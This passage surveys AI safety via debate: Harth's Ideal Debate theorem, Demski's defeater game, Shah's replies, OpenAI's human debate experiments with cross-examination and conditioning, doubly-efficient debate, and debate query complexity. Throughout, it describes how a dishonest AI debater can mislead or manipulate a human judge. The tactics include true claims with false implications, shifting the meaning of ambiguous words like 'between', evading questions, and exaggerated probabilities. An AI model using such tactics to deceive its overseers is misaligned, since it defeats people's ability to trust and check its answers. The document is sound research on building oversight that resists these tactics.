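Alice can also lower the difficulty by rearranging an argument. Harth takes an exercise from a linear algebra textbook about an operator *T*, a rule that turns each vector in seven-dimensional space into another. The task is to prove that *T*<sup>2</sup> + *T* + *I* is not nilpotent, meaning that applying it over and over never turns every vector into zero. (*I* is the operator that leaves vectors unchanged.)

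The proof starts from a theorem that *T* multiplies some nonzero vector *v* by a number λ. Then *T*<sup>2</sup> + *T* + *I* multiplies *v* by α = λ<sup>2</sup> + λ + 1, which is positive because it equals (λ + ½)<sup>2</sup> + ¾. Each further application of *T*<sup>2</sup> + *T* + *I* multiplies the result by α again, so it is never zero.

Harth first splits this proof into seven claims. If Bob disputes the equation λ<sup>2</sup> + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)<sup>2</sup> + ¾, the judge needs only school algebra to verify it. But Harth prefers an explanation with three items: that *v* exists, that *T*<sup>2</sup> + *T* + *I* multiplies *v* by some positive number α, and that these two statements imply the result. The judge doesn't need to know how Alice found α if Bob disputes the implication, or what α is for if he disputes α.

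One reader of Harth's posts objected that a judge can't evaluate a final statement alone if it contains letters that Alice defined two levels up. Harth agreed that a statement in the model can depend on any amount of context beyond its own words. Statements late in a debate therefore tend to be harder. Harth answered that Alice can hide most of the complexity, as she does with α. She can say that a function with certain properties exists, and if Bob doesn't dispute this, she never has to describe its construction, which might have taken pages.

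### When an honest debater can win

Let *D*<sub>0</sub> be the set of true statements that the judge can verify directly, which are those with difficulty at most 1. For each *k* ≥ 0, *D*<sub>k+1</sub> contains everything in *D*<sub>k</sub> and every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of items in *D*<sub>k</sub>. *D* is the union of these sets. With the difficulties in the table, *a*<sub>2</sub> to *a*<sub>5</sub> are in *D*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub> first appears in *D*<sub>1</sub>, and *s*<sub>0</sub> first appears in *D*<sub>2</sub>.

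Harth's theorem is that an honest Alice can win exactly when the correct answer is in *D*. The proof uses induction on *k* to show the slightly more precise result that a statement is in *D*<sub>k</sub> exactly when Alice has a winning tree for it at most *k* explanations deep.

When *k* is 0, Alice gives no explanation, so she wins exactly when the judge can verify the statement directly.

Suppose the result holds for *k*. If a statement *s* enters at *D*<sub>k+1</sub>, it has an explanation whose items are all in *D*<sub>k</sub>, so Alice has a winning tree at most *k* deep for each item. She puts these trees below the explanation. Whichever item Bob points to, play continues in that item's winning tree, so the combined tree wins and is at most *k* + 1 deep.

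Conversely, if *s* has a winning tree that is *k* + 1 deep, then whichever item Bob chooses from the explanation at the top, the tree below it is a winning tree for that item, at most *k* deep. Every item in the explanation is therefore in *D*<sub>k</sub>, so *s* is in *D*<sub>k+1</sub>.

The definition of *D* doesn't involve the debaters. Even when two extremely capable systems argue against each other, the result depends only on the judge and on which explanations exist. The theorem doesn't establish which answers are in *D*. There is good reason to expect that many mathematical answers are, because formal proofs already break down into tiny steps. Nobody has shown that the right answer to a question about economic policy or the safety of a drug can be fully explained in such small steps.

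### Defending a false answer

So far Alice has been honest. In the language of protocols, the theorem is about completeness, and a debate also needs soundness.

Suppose Alice claims that 9 is prime. She supports this with a list of four statements: 3 is prime, 5 is prime, 7 is prime, and these three facts imply that 9 is prime. The first three statements are true and the fourth is false, so Bob can challenge the fourth. If Alice had to list only the facts, her list would contain no false statement for Bob to challenge.

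Harth assumes that every explanation for a false statement contains at least one false item. This is natural, because if all the items were true, including the implication, the conclusion would be true too. Bob can therefore pick a false item at each level of the tree, as in the earlier example with a million leaves, so whenever Alice ends the debate, the judge is looking at a false statement.

Alice can then win only if the judge verifies a false statement. Harth had conflicting intuitions about how likely this is. The judge should accept only simple statements, and it seems extremely hard to find one that looks obviously true but is false. But the judge is human, and the opponent may be a superintelligent AI.

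### What the model leaves out

The theorem assumes that both debaters are maximally powerful. A weaker Alice might miss the best explanation and lose with a true answer. A weaker Bob might not find the most difficult item, which would let Alice win with an answer outside *D*. Harth didn't know whether these effects would cancel out, and also regarded the obfuscated arguments problem as a serious practical obstacle.

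The strict format could also let Alice manipulate the judge through her explanations. She decides when the debate ends and writes everything the judge reads, and Bob has no way to report manipulation. Harth thought that running Ideal Debate literally would probably be "a recipe for disaster". At the very least, Harth wanted the judge to be able to stop the game early and Bob to be able to report manipulation. But these changes would loosen the strict structure that the theorem depends on.

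Another reader objected that a game in which only one side makes statements needs a judge who accepts only what is completely true, which seemed hard to achieve outside formal mathematics. The reader suggested letting the debaters take turns defending their answers and, if the judge accepted both final statements, giving the win to the debater with the shorter path. The objection is a good one, because a judge who demands certainty will reject many correct answers about the world, while a more lenient judge could let a dishonest Alice end on a statement that is only nearly true.

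Harth was still moderately optimistic and later put the chance that Ideal Debate works at perhaps 60%, though there is no way to test this estimate.

### Attacking arguments with defeaters

Harth's condition is demanding because it requires every part of an answer to break down into pieces that the judge can verify. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* looks for an argument for debate without this requirement. Demski's basic unit is the defeater, an explanation of what is wrong with a proposal or an argument. His central assumption is that every bad argument has one. A misleading defeater is itself a bad argument, so it has a defeater too. The idea builds on Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome violates someone's values, it is possible to explain to that person why.

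In Demski's game, one player makes a proposal and the players take turns responding. After each turn, the judge considers the new contribution, assuming that nobody will defeat it. A player who seems to have decisively defeated the previous argument gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. A player who concedes or says something unconvincing scores nothing. The debate has some chance of ending after each turn.

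Demski gives an example in which someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person might move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. This convinces the judge. The first system replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. This convinces the judge again, the second system concedes, and both finish with −1.

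The uneven scoring is supposed to make players concede when they have no honest argument left. Suppose a player can make a false objection that will convince the judge until the opponent refutes it, and the debate ends before the refutation with probability *p*. If a defeated player lost only 1 point, the objection would earn 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* points on average, so it would always be worth trying. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half.

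Demski is mainly worried about judges who make mistakes. In one example, a judge who must approve a delivery route accepts any route that the AI system describes as "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distances. Further rounds of debate let the other player point this out. These rounds correct the judge's errors but do not necessarily allow the judge to settle harder problems.

This limits what the game can do. A single objection can defeat a bad route by showing where the distances are wrong. But in the debate about the number of primes below 2<sup>100</sup>, if Bob replies that Alice has miscounted the lower half of the range, he only gives the judge another number that can't be checked directly. In the usual analysis, the judge relies on Bob having been able to pursue any error to the end. Demski doesn't want judges to assume this during training, when the debaters may not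 yet be honest. The game therefore seems suited to problems like those in NP, where a short argument can establish the answer. To handle harder problems, Demski suggests training debaters with an unaided judge, then letting the judge consult them while training the next set.

### Does Demski's argument need decomposition after all?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied by separating two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can answer any question directly or split it into subquestions and combine the answers. The weak version requires only that a tree of subquestions exists in which the person can verify every leaf, and can verify each higher answer assuming the answers below it are correct. Debate needs only the weak version, because the debaters find the tree.

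The difference can be large. In a toy case adapted from one of Harth's exercises, an answer has a million possible explanations, only one of which the judge can verify. A person who looks at a hundred at random has a one in ten thousand chance of finding it, while a maximally powerful debater always finds it.

Shah later noted that Harth had derived the weak version as the condition for honesty to be an equilibrium, a state in which a debater can't do better by lying. Shah's wording requires the judge to verify each inference directly, while Harth lets the debaters argue about inferences too. The two conditions agree if the implication is listed as one of the subanswers, because the remaining step is then trivial.

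Shah also claimed that Demski's assumption already implied the weak version. The tree for an answer starts with the best objection to it, followed by the best reply to that objection, and so on until nobody has a reply. The judge can verify this tree if the judge can trust the players to always find the best objection.

Demski's first counterexample was a question about what Plato had for lunch on a particular day. If the true answer is fish but no evidence survives, no tree of arguments could establish it. Shah answered that a "correct" answer should mean one that somebody could justify, so the right response would be that nobody can know. Demski then turned to problems in PSPACE, where an answer may be justified, but only by an enormous argument. To defeat a wrong argument of that size, a player might have to find a flaw deep inside it and explain that flaw to the judge in a single step,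 and Demski had no reason to think this would always be possible.

In a further example, about the rules, one player argues that 2 + 2 = 4, because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The other argues that the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 is one less than that. When asked which of the first player's steps is wrong, the second player says that the argument may be too large to search, but that something in it must be wrong. If the rules allow this, the second player can keep adding support for 5 without ever addressing the argument for 4. Shah preferred rules under which players must attack specific parts of each other's arguments. Harth's game has such a rule, because Bob can only point to an item.

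Shah asked what would happen if every argument, honest or not, had a defeater that convinced the judge. The opening player could then lie, and the other player might concede at once for fear of losing 2 points after an honest objection. The game would not distinguish honest players from dishonest ones. Demski conceded that the uneven scoring had little merit, and Shah eventually conceded that Demski's assumptions do not seem to imply the weak hypothesis.

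Others questioned the assumption about defeaters. One commenter pointed out that even if someone can describe a flaw, the judge still has to see that the description fits the argument. Another thought that refuting a misleading argument often takes longer than making it, so two very capable debaters might just trade plausible remarks.

Demski still thought that every argument might have some convincing reply, and hoped that AI systems in training would find honest replies more easily than dishonest ones. No scoring rule can guarantee that training will go this way. Demski wrote that spelling out the argument had somewhat lowered their confidence in debate.

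## Implications, ambiguity and dependence in debates between people

Harth and Demski made abstract arguments about debate. From 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested it with human debaters standing in for AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to a layperson hiring a physicist. If the layperson pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy or wrong ones. The team wanted rules under which an honest expert would reliably beat a dishonest one in a debate judged by a layperson.

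Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. Judges were meant to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

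### From free text to fixed rounds

The first debates had few rules. The debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the results were poor even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters avoided having their mistakes exposed, although in theory an honest debater can steer the argument towards those mistakes. When asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg's density varied, one dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one.

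Beth Barnes, who worked on the experiments, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that more careful reading would not have solved this. A judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot tell which accusation to pursue, but the debaters can, so the rules should use their knowledge.

The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time. The argument has to fit into 250 characters, including the statement it supports. They then have another 250 characters for objections, which can target a single claim or the overall structure of the opponent's argument. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debate ends when no challenged objection is left or the rounds run out, and whoever wins the last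 round wins the debate.

The judge has to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so any claim that both accept counts as true, and a debater caught lying loses. The assumption will often be false while AI systems are still learning. The team argued that this doesn't change the best strategy, as long as honesty beats every form of dishonesty under these rules. But they worried that systems might struggle to learn honesty if the judge never rewarded a debater for being a little less dishonest.

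Someone also has to choose which objection to pursue. In 2019 the team let the dishonest debater choose, to test the rules under bad conditions. If the choice goes to a random debater instead, a dishonest one can return to the same question at every opportunity, and the debate may never end. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the solution they had adopted by December 2020, deducting a small part of a debater's score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lose points several times and regain them by exposing it, but a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

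### True claims with a false implication

Some dishonest arguments contained no false claim. The debater broke the problem down in the wrong way, then filled in the parts with true statements. For example, a debater who wants to show that the water level falls when the ice cube melts could say:

- Part of the air bubble is below the waterline.
- When the ice melts, the air escapes.
- Air that has escaped takes up no room in the water.

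All three claims can be true. But the cube displaces water according to its weight, so the space inside the bubble makes no difference. If the honest debater has to pick one of the three to dispute, they will lose the next round.

The 2019 rules allowed objections to the structure of an argument, and the later rules provide for them by adding a question to every argument: given the answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? The honest debater can contest this question instead of the three claims about the bubble, and explain that displacement depends on weight. The judge then decides whether the claims support the conclusion, without having to decide whether they are true.

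The added question serves the same purpose as Harth's implication statement but is less strict, because the judge only compares two answers instead of verifying that the premises imply the conclusion. This suits physics puzzles and most practical questions, where good reasons often don't amount to a proof. Barnes and Christiano applied the same comparison to every other question in the debate, because many sentences have no clear truth value. Their example is "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call either true or false when France has no king.

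### How many primes are there between 0 and 10?

Splitting arguments into parts also made it easier to exploit ambiguous words such as "between". For example, there are four primes between 0 and 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater claims there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater disputes the first count, the dishonest debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If they dispute the second, the dishonest debater lists 5 and 7. If they object that the total doesn't follow from the two counts, the dishonest debater can say that the ranges don't overlap.

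Each reply is reasonable by itself. The trick is that "between" changes its meaning according to which part is under attack.

| Where 5 belongs | "Three between 0 and 5" | "Two between 5 and 10" | Do the two counts give the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ranges | True | True | No, 5 counts twice |
| Lower range only | True | False, only 7 | Yes |
| Upper range only | False, only 2 and 3 | True | Yes |
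| Neither range | False | False | No, 5 is missing |

No single interpretation makes the whole argument work, but each part is acceptable under at least one interpretation. A judge who sees only one part can't detect the switch between interpretations.

More generally, a debater can argue for *Y* by claiming that an ambiguous statement *X* is true and that *X* implies *Y*, when *X* is true only on a reading that doesn't imply *Y*. The judge can miss this if facts and inferences are separated, because the judge may check the fact under that reading or the inference under another, but never both together.

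When there were only two readings, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent meant. The physics debates were harder. In one, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg in a full tub, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the total displacement of ice and air together does not change. "Displacement" could also refer to the water or the air that the iceberg displaces, and "due to the iceberg" could refer to volume or to weight. The honest debater could try to explain the switch in meaning in 250 characters, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably.

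The puzzles could also be ambiguous, so the later experiments included a "question-definer", who explained what the original question meant. This person knew no more physics than the judge and saw the debaters' questions about the wording but not the debate.

### Cross-examination

Barnes at first wanted debaters to write down every claim they might need before the debate began. This would have stopped them from changing their story, but there are far too many possible lines of attack to prepare for. Barnes told Filan that the solution came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who suggested asking a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

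In cross-examination, the system saves a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy a question, with the question and answer each limited to 200 characters. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning for its statement. The opponent can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and show the judge whichever answer helps most. This happens outside the main debate and takes almost none of the judge's time.

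In a debate about the primes up to 20, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater disputes the claim that there are two primes in this range, since 7 is the only one. If the copy had included 5 in both ranges, the honest debater would instead have disputed the step from the two counts to the total. If different copies gave different answers, the honest debater could show the judge the contradiction.

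The same method works on the iceberg. The honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If it covers only the ice, the displacement can increase without the water spilling over, so the honest debater attacks the inference. If it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the whole iceberg sinks, because the air escapes instead. A copy could also refuse to answer clearly. The team hoped the honest debater could then rephrase the question and quote the refusal as evidence of evasion, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

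Cross-examination works best if the honest debater can predict what the copy will say before choosing where to attack. The team expected this to be possible because both debaters would be copies of the same model. A reader objected that identical debaters might still spend their effort on different things if given different tasks. The reply was that the debaters could share their activations, the internal values a model computes as it works, as well as their trained weights. Irving and colleagues suggested something similar in 2018, noting that it would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

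Training poses another problem. A dishonest debater benefits when its answers are unpredictable to the opponent but consistent with those of its own copies. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must choose the same move but cannot coordinate in secret. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, so training might never converge.

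### Cross-examining people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team designed substitutes for saved copies. In one, the debaters tell each other as much as possible about what they mean. If an answer surprises the questioner, both return to the round where the disputed words appeared, settle the answer and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

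The other version uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while their partners debate. If a debater suspects that an opponent's answer depends on what has happened since the original statement, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and guesses which one the opponent's partner gave. A correct guess wins the debate for the challenger's team. The researchers had not tested this when they described it, and a reader pointed out that a debater who thinks they have less than an even chance of winning should challenge at once, because a blind guess is right half the time. Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler arrangement in which the teammate answers the questions, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

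The evidence that cross-examination helps people consists of several worked examples that the team found promising, with no measured success rate. *Debate is efficient with your time* later used the term "cross-examination" for a different procedure, in which one debater carries out a computation and the other points to a single step for checking, with no saved copies. Researchers are still interested in the older method, which the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists among the alternative debate protocols.

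### From PSPACE to NEXP

In the mathematical model, a debate without cross-examination can settle only problems in PSPACE, because an algorithm can work out who would win by going through the possible debates one at a time, using about as much memory as one transcript. The team proved that cross-examination raises this limit to NEXP, which includes all of PSPACE. NEXP contains the problems whose yes answers have a certificate that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

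A computation with 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps shows where the extra power comes from. A dishonest debater states what the computer's memory contains at the beginning, middle and end. If the contents are short enough to write out, *n* rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a single step.

But the contents may be too long for the judge to read, so the debater can only describe them loosely. After a couple of rounds, there may be exponentially many middle states that fit the first half and exponentially many that fit the second, but none that fit both. The honest debater then can't tell which half to challenge. This is the same problem as in the primes example, except that the ambiguity is in the contents of a whole memory instead of the word "between".

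With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate for any digit of the memory at any step. If the copy tends to give the same answer each time, its answers form a complete record of the computation, which serves as the exponentially long certificate without anyone having to write it down. The honest debater finds an incorrect step in this record and directs the debate to it, and the judge can check that step because it involves only a few digits. If the dishonest debater changes one of these digits to make the step look right, the honest debater asks the early copy for it several times and shows that the answers differ from the changed digit.

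This result assumes optimal play. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a method reaches a class if a person who knew the model was optimal would be right to trust its answers to any problem in that class, even if the person could not verify them. An honest debater in the example above must also be able to find one bad step among exponentially many. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in MA, a class similar to NP except that the checker may use random numbers. Cross-examination therefore would not let real debaters reach anything close to all of NEXP, though it remains a good remedy for shifting meanings.

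### When one of two claims must be false

In the cases so far, the honest debater knows what is wrong with each argument once the words are clear. But often the honest debater is unsure and needs to state probabilities, which requires a different way of scoring. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks the debater whose probability was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100.

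Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best average score by stating what they believe. One such rule gives each debater the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct outcome. The dishonest debater is ahead by about 0.03 in the 98 cases and behind by about 7.6 in the other two. On average, exaggerating lowers the dishonest debater's score by about 0.12 per question.

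Even accurate probabilities can mislead if the claims depend on each other. Imagine a debate about whether a key is in a desk with two drawers. The honest debater saw someone put it in the desk, but not in which drawer. The dishonest debater argues that the key isn't there:

- *A*: It is not in the top drawer.
- *B*: It is not in the bottom drawer.

Exactly one of these two claims is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which, so the honest answer to each question is 50%. A judge who treats the answers as independent multiplies them and gets a 25% chance that both claims are true, but the honest debater knows the chance is zero. The error is larger with ten drawers, where the honest answer for each drawer is 90% and multiplying the ten answers gives about 35%. The probabilities are correct for each drawer, but they leave out the fact that exactly one claim is false.

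The remedy is conditioning, which means that when a debater asks a series of questions, both debaters answer each one assuming that the questioner's earlier answers are correct. The honest debater still gives *A* a probability of 50%, but now gives *B* 0%, because if the key isn't in the top drawer it must be in the bottom one. The chance that both claims are true is 50% × 0%, which is zero. With ten drawers, the answers fall from 90% to zero, so the product is again zero.

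Conditioning also gives the honest debater a definite claim to dispute. Although they cannot say that either *A* or *B* is false, they can say that *B* is false if *A* is true. They still have to persuade the judge that the key went into the desk. In the physics debates, this could mean defending the whole case for the right answer. Barnes and Christiano still encountered arguments with flaws that neither debater could locate.

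### Statements are not strings

Conditioning and cross-examination both restore some of a step's context. The probability of *B* by itself can differ from its probability given *A*, and the claim that there are "two primes between 5 and 10" is true or false depending on a choice the debater made earlier. Harth wrote that statements are not strings, because the same words can express different statements. Harth's model leaves out this ambiguity by assuming that something like cross-examination keeps Alice consistent. She may use a term before defining it, as long as she doesn't change its meaning afterwards.

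A real judge has to work out what the debaters mean from their words alone. In the 2019 debates, the judge received the transcript of every round and was supposed to concentrate on the last one, looking back when a claim was unclear. Debaters could label a piece of text with a number and write "(3) implies (4)", and the judge could trust that each number pointed to the right text. But the judge still had to interpret that text. If (3) contained "the iceberg", the judge had to find out whether this included the air. In the later version that Barnes described to Filan, the judge didn't see the full transcript, only one question, the two answers to it, and the supporting questions and answers.

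This makes the judge in the 2018 paper, who can follow only three statements at a time, less reliable than the comparison with Go suggests. An amateur can check a Go move by looking at the board, because the board contains everything that matters from earlier moves. Irving and colleagues note that their theorem still holds for such a judge if the statements have polynomial size, which is long enough to repeat whatever the next step needs. A debater limited to 250 characters can't repeat all of that, so the judge has to look back through the debate or rely on the opponent to notice when a word has changed its meaning.

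## How few steps a judge needs to read

The judges of the physics debates had to keep looking back at earlier rounds because nobody had fixed in advance how one statement should lead to the next. When the debaters follow a procedure known in advance, the judge can read far less. In a *single-step challenge*, one debater writes out the result of every step, the other names one result that does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step.

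### One wrong gate

The simplest kind of procedure is a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits (values of 0 or 1) into one. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. The circuit in this table works out whether a committee of three has passed a motion, where 1 is a vote in favour. The votes are *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0 and *x*<sub>3</sub> = 1, so the motion passes, but Alice claims that it fails.

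| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Alice's value | Does Alice's value follow from its inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub> AND *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| *g*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub> OR *x*<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| *g*<sub>3</sub> | *g*<sub>2</sub> AND *x*<sub>3</sub> | 1 | 0 | No |
| *g*<sub>4</sub> (the result) | *g*<sub>1</sub> OR *g*<sub>3</sub> | 1 | 0 | Yes |

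Bob names *g*<sub>3</sub>. The judge reads Alice's 0 there, reads the two inputs, which are both 1, and rules against her.

Alice could have put the lie somewhere else, but if the result is wrong, at least one gate must have a value that doesn't follow from its inputs. If every value followed from its inputs, every value from the votes to the result would be correct. If Alice is right and writes the true values, Bob has no error to find.

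Two of Alice's values are false, but only one of them is a bad inference. The 0 at *g*<sub>4</sub> is false because the motion passed, but it follows from the 0s she wrote at *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>3</sub>, so Bob would lose if he named *g*<sub>4</sub>. He has to name the other false value, where the error began. The only facts in this debate are the three votes, which the judge can look up.

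### Dividing the dispute in half

Bisection, which Irving and colleagues applied to long chains of reasoning, also leaves the judge a single step to check. For a computation, Alice states everything in the procedure's memory at the halfway point, and Bob reruns the first half. If he gets a different state, he disputes the first half. Otherwise, he disputes the second. They then split the disputed half in the same way, and continue until one step remains. Each rerun is half as long as the one before, so all of Bob's reruns together take less time than running the procedure once.

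Bisection requires Alice to write less than a single-step challenge does, but the judge has to read more. Suppose a procedure takes a million steps and its memory holds a thousand bits. Bisection takes about 20 rounds, in which Alice writes about 20,000 bits, while a single-step challenge requires her to write at least a million. But the bisection judge has to check that every state Alice gives is possible, and so has to read all 20,000 bits. With a memory of a million bits, that judge would have to read about 20 million. The judge of a single-step challenge reads a few bits in either case. Bisection therefore suits long computations that need little memory, and the single-step challenge is better when there is plenty of storage but the judge has little time.

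### A public procedure with human judgments in it

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues used both methods in a model they called doubly-efficient debate. The name refers to the limits on both the honest debater, who gets polynomial time, and the judge, who gets much less. The dishonest debater can have unlimited time, so a proof in this model shows that telling the truth can be easier than lying.

Everyone in the debate knows a procedure *M* that would settle the question in *T* steps. Most of the steps are mechanical, and some are yes-or-no questions to the human-judgment oracle. In the simpler version of the model, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the honest debater always wins. The table compares the requirements with those in the 2018 model, using figures from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. *S* is the size of the memory, *l* is the length of a question to the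 oracle, and O(...) means "at most some fixed multiple of".

| | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 model | Unlimited | Polynomial | Polynomial in *T* |
| Bisection | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | At most one |
| Single-step challenge | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | At most one |

An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the procedure once. The extra factor of log *T* comes from keeping track of the current position in memory.

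Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the model with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice follows a set procedure and records each step. She searches for studies, drops any with clear methodological flaws, keeps only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combines what remains in a standard statistical analysis. Suppose she marks the twelfth study as flawed. Bob could object that she copied the wrong study into the question, that people would not consider the study flawed, or that she called it flawed but still included its results. The first and third objections are about whether she carried out the procedure's next step correctly, which a computer or a clerk can check, but the second needs a person who can judge a study's methods.

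The model therefore separates facts from inferences more strictly than Harth's does. In Harth's game, the debaters can dispute whether some statements imply another, and a person may have to decide. Here *M* determines what follows from what, as inference rules do in a formal proof, and people only answer particular questions. The drawback is that nobody in the debate can object to *M*, so if dropping flawed studies in this way gives a biased sample, Bob can't point that out.

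A second version of the model partly removes this restriction. Alice first proposes her own plan and argues that it is sound. The public procedure is then to check each step of her argument and carry out the plan. The questions for the oracle now include whether the plan makes sense. The theorem for this version covers any solution that people could have verified by going through the entire argument, however long that took, but not solutions whose arguments they couldn't follow even with unlimited patience.

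The model also assumes that the debaters predict human answers accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the debate running after training, with no people involved. Users would trust Alice's output as long as Bob raised no objection.

### When people disagree

Reviewers often disagree about whether a study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent this with an oracle that returns yes with a fixed probability, such as 75%, and draws a new answer each time. The procedure's result then varies too, so the right answer is yes if the procedure would return yes more than two thirds of the time, and no if less than one third of the time.

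Alice can no longer just record the answer to a question, because there isn't a single answer. The debaters instead go through the procedure like this:

1. Alice states the probability *p* that the next entry in the record is a yes.
2. A separate copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number. The two are added and any whole part is dropped, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
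3. If the result is at most *p*, the entry is yes, and otherwise it is no.
4. If Bob thinks *p* is wrong, he can stop the debate. The judge then puts the question to many people, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from *p*.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict.

The sum in the second step is random if either number is, so a dishonest debater can't arrange a run of lucky answers. This is cross-examination in the original sense because it depends on copies that don't know what the other side has chosen.

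Alice could still cheat by shifting every probability by an amount too small for a survey to detect. In some procedures these shifts add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *M* to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that for any other oracle O′,

|P(*M* says yes with O) − P(*M* says yes with O′)| < *K* × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question).

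Suppose a procedure returns yes only if the answers to a thousand questions are all yes. If every answer is certain to be yes, so is the result. If the probability of each yes drops to 99.9%, the probability of a final yes drops to about 37%, so *K* has to be more than 630. Suppose instead that the procedure returns the majority answer to 1,001 questions, each of which is answered yes 90% of the time. Lowering each probability by a tenth of a percentage point then makes practically no difference, and a *K* of 3 is enough.

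The proof uses this condition to show that Alice has no good way to mislead the judge. If she stays close to the true probabilities at every step, the debate is equivalent to running *M* with a slightly different oracle, and the condition guarantees nearly the same result. If she strays far from the truth at any step, Bob stops the debate there and the survey reveals the error. The judge says yes at least 60% of the time when the right answer is yes and Alice is honest, and at most 40% of the time when the right answer is no and Bob is honest. Repeating the debate widens the gap between these rates.

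The honest debater now needs O(*K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T*) time, the judge needs O(*K*<sup>2</sup> + *l* log *T*) time, and the number of human answers is O(*K*<sup>2</sup>). For any procedure with *T* steps, *K* is at most of order *T*, but the judge saves time only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. In the best case *K* is constant, and so is the number of human answers, however long the procedure is.

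That constant number of judgments is very large. The protocol as written has the judge collect 192*d*<sup>2</sup> ln 100 answers to the disputed question, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. This comes to about 20 million answers when *K* is 1 and nearly 180 million when *K* is 3. Numbers this large make the proof easier, and a more careful analysis might well reduce them.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a Lean proof that the protocol gives the right answer with the stated probabilities. It measures time only by the number of oracle queries and doesn't cover memory. Some of its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise trusting the Lean version when in doubt.

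### Twenty-three bits out of a million

*Debate is efficient with your time*, a paper from February 2026, studies how much of a debate a judge must read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose the question is to compute a function *f*, which takes *n* input bits and outputs 0 or 1. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1. Both know the input, and they take turns writing bits. The judge then reads bits from the input or the debate one at a time, choosing each one based on what it has read so far. The *debate query complexity* of *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the correct verdict, provided the debater arguing for the correct answer plays well.

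The main upper bound comes from the single-step challenge. If a circuit with *s* gates computes *f*, then DQC(*f*) ≤ log *s* + 3, where the logarithm is to base 2. Alice, who argues for 0, writes the value of every gate. Bob writes the number of one gate, which takes log *s* bits. The judge reads this number and then three more bits, which are Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs. Everyone knows the circuit, so the judge knows what kind of gate it is and where its inputs come from. Bob wins if the gate's value is wrong for those inputs. He also wins if he named the final gate and Alice wrote 1 there, because that contradicts her claim. Otherwise Alice wins. As with the committee's votes, Bob can name a winning gate exactly when the claim is false.

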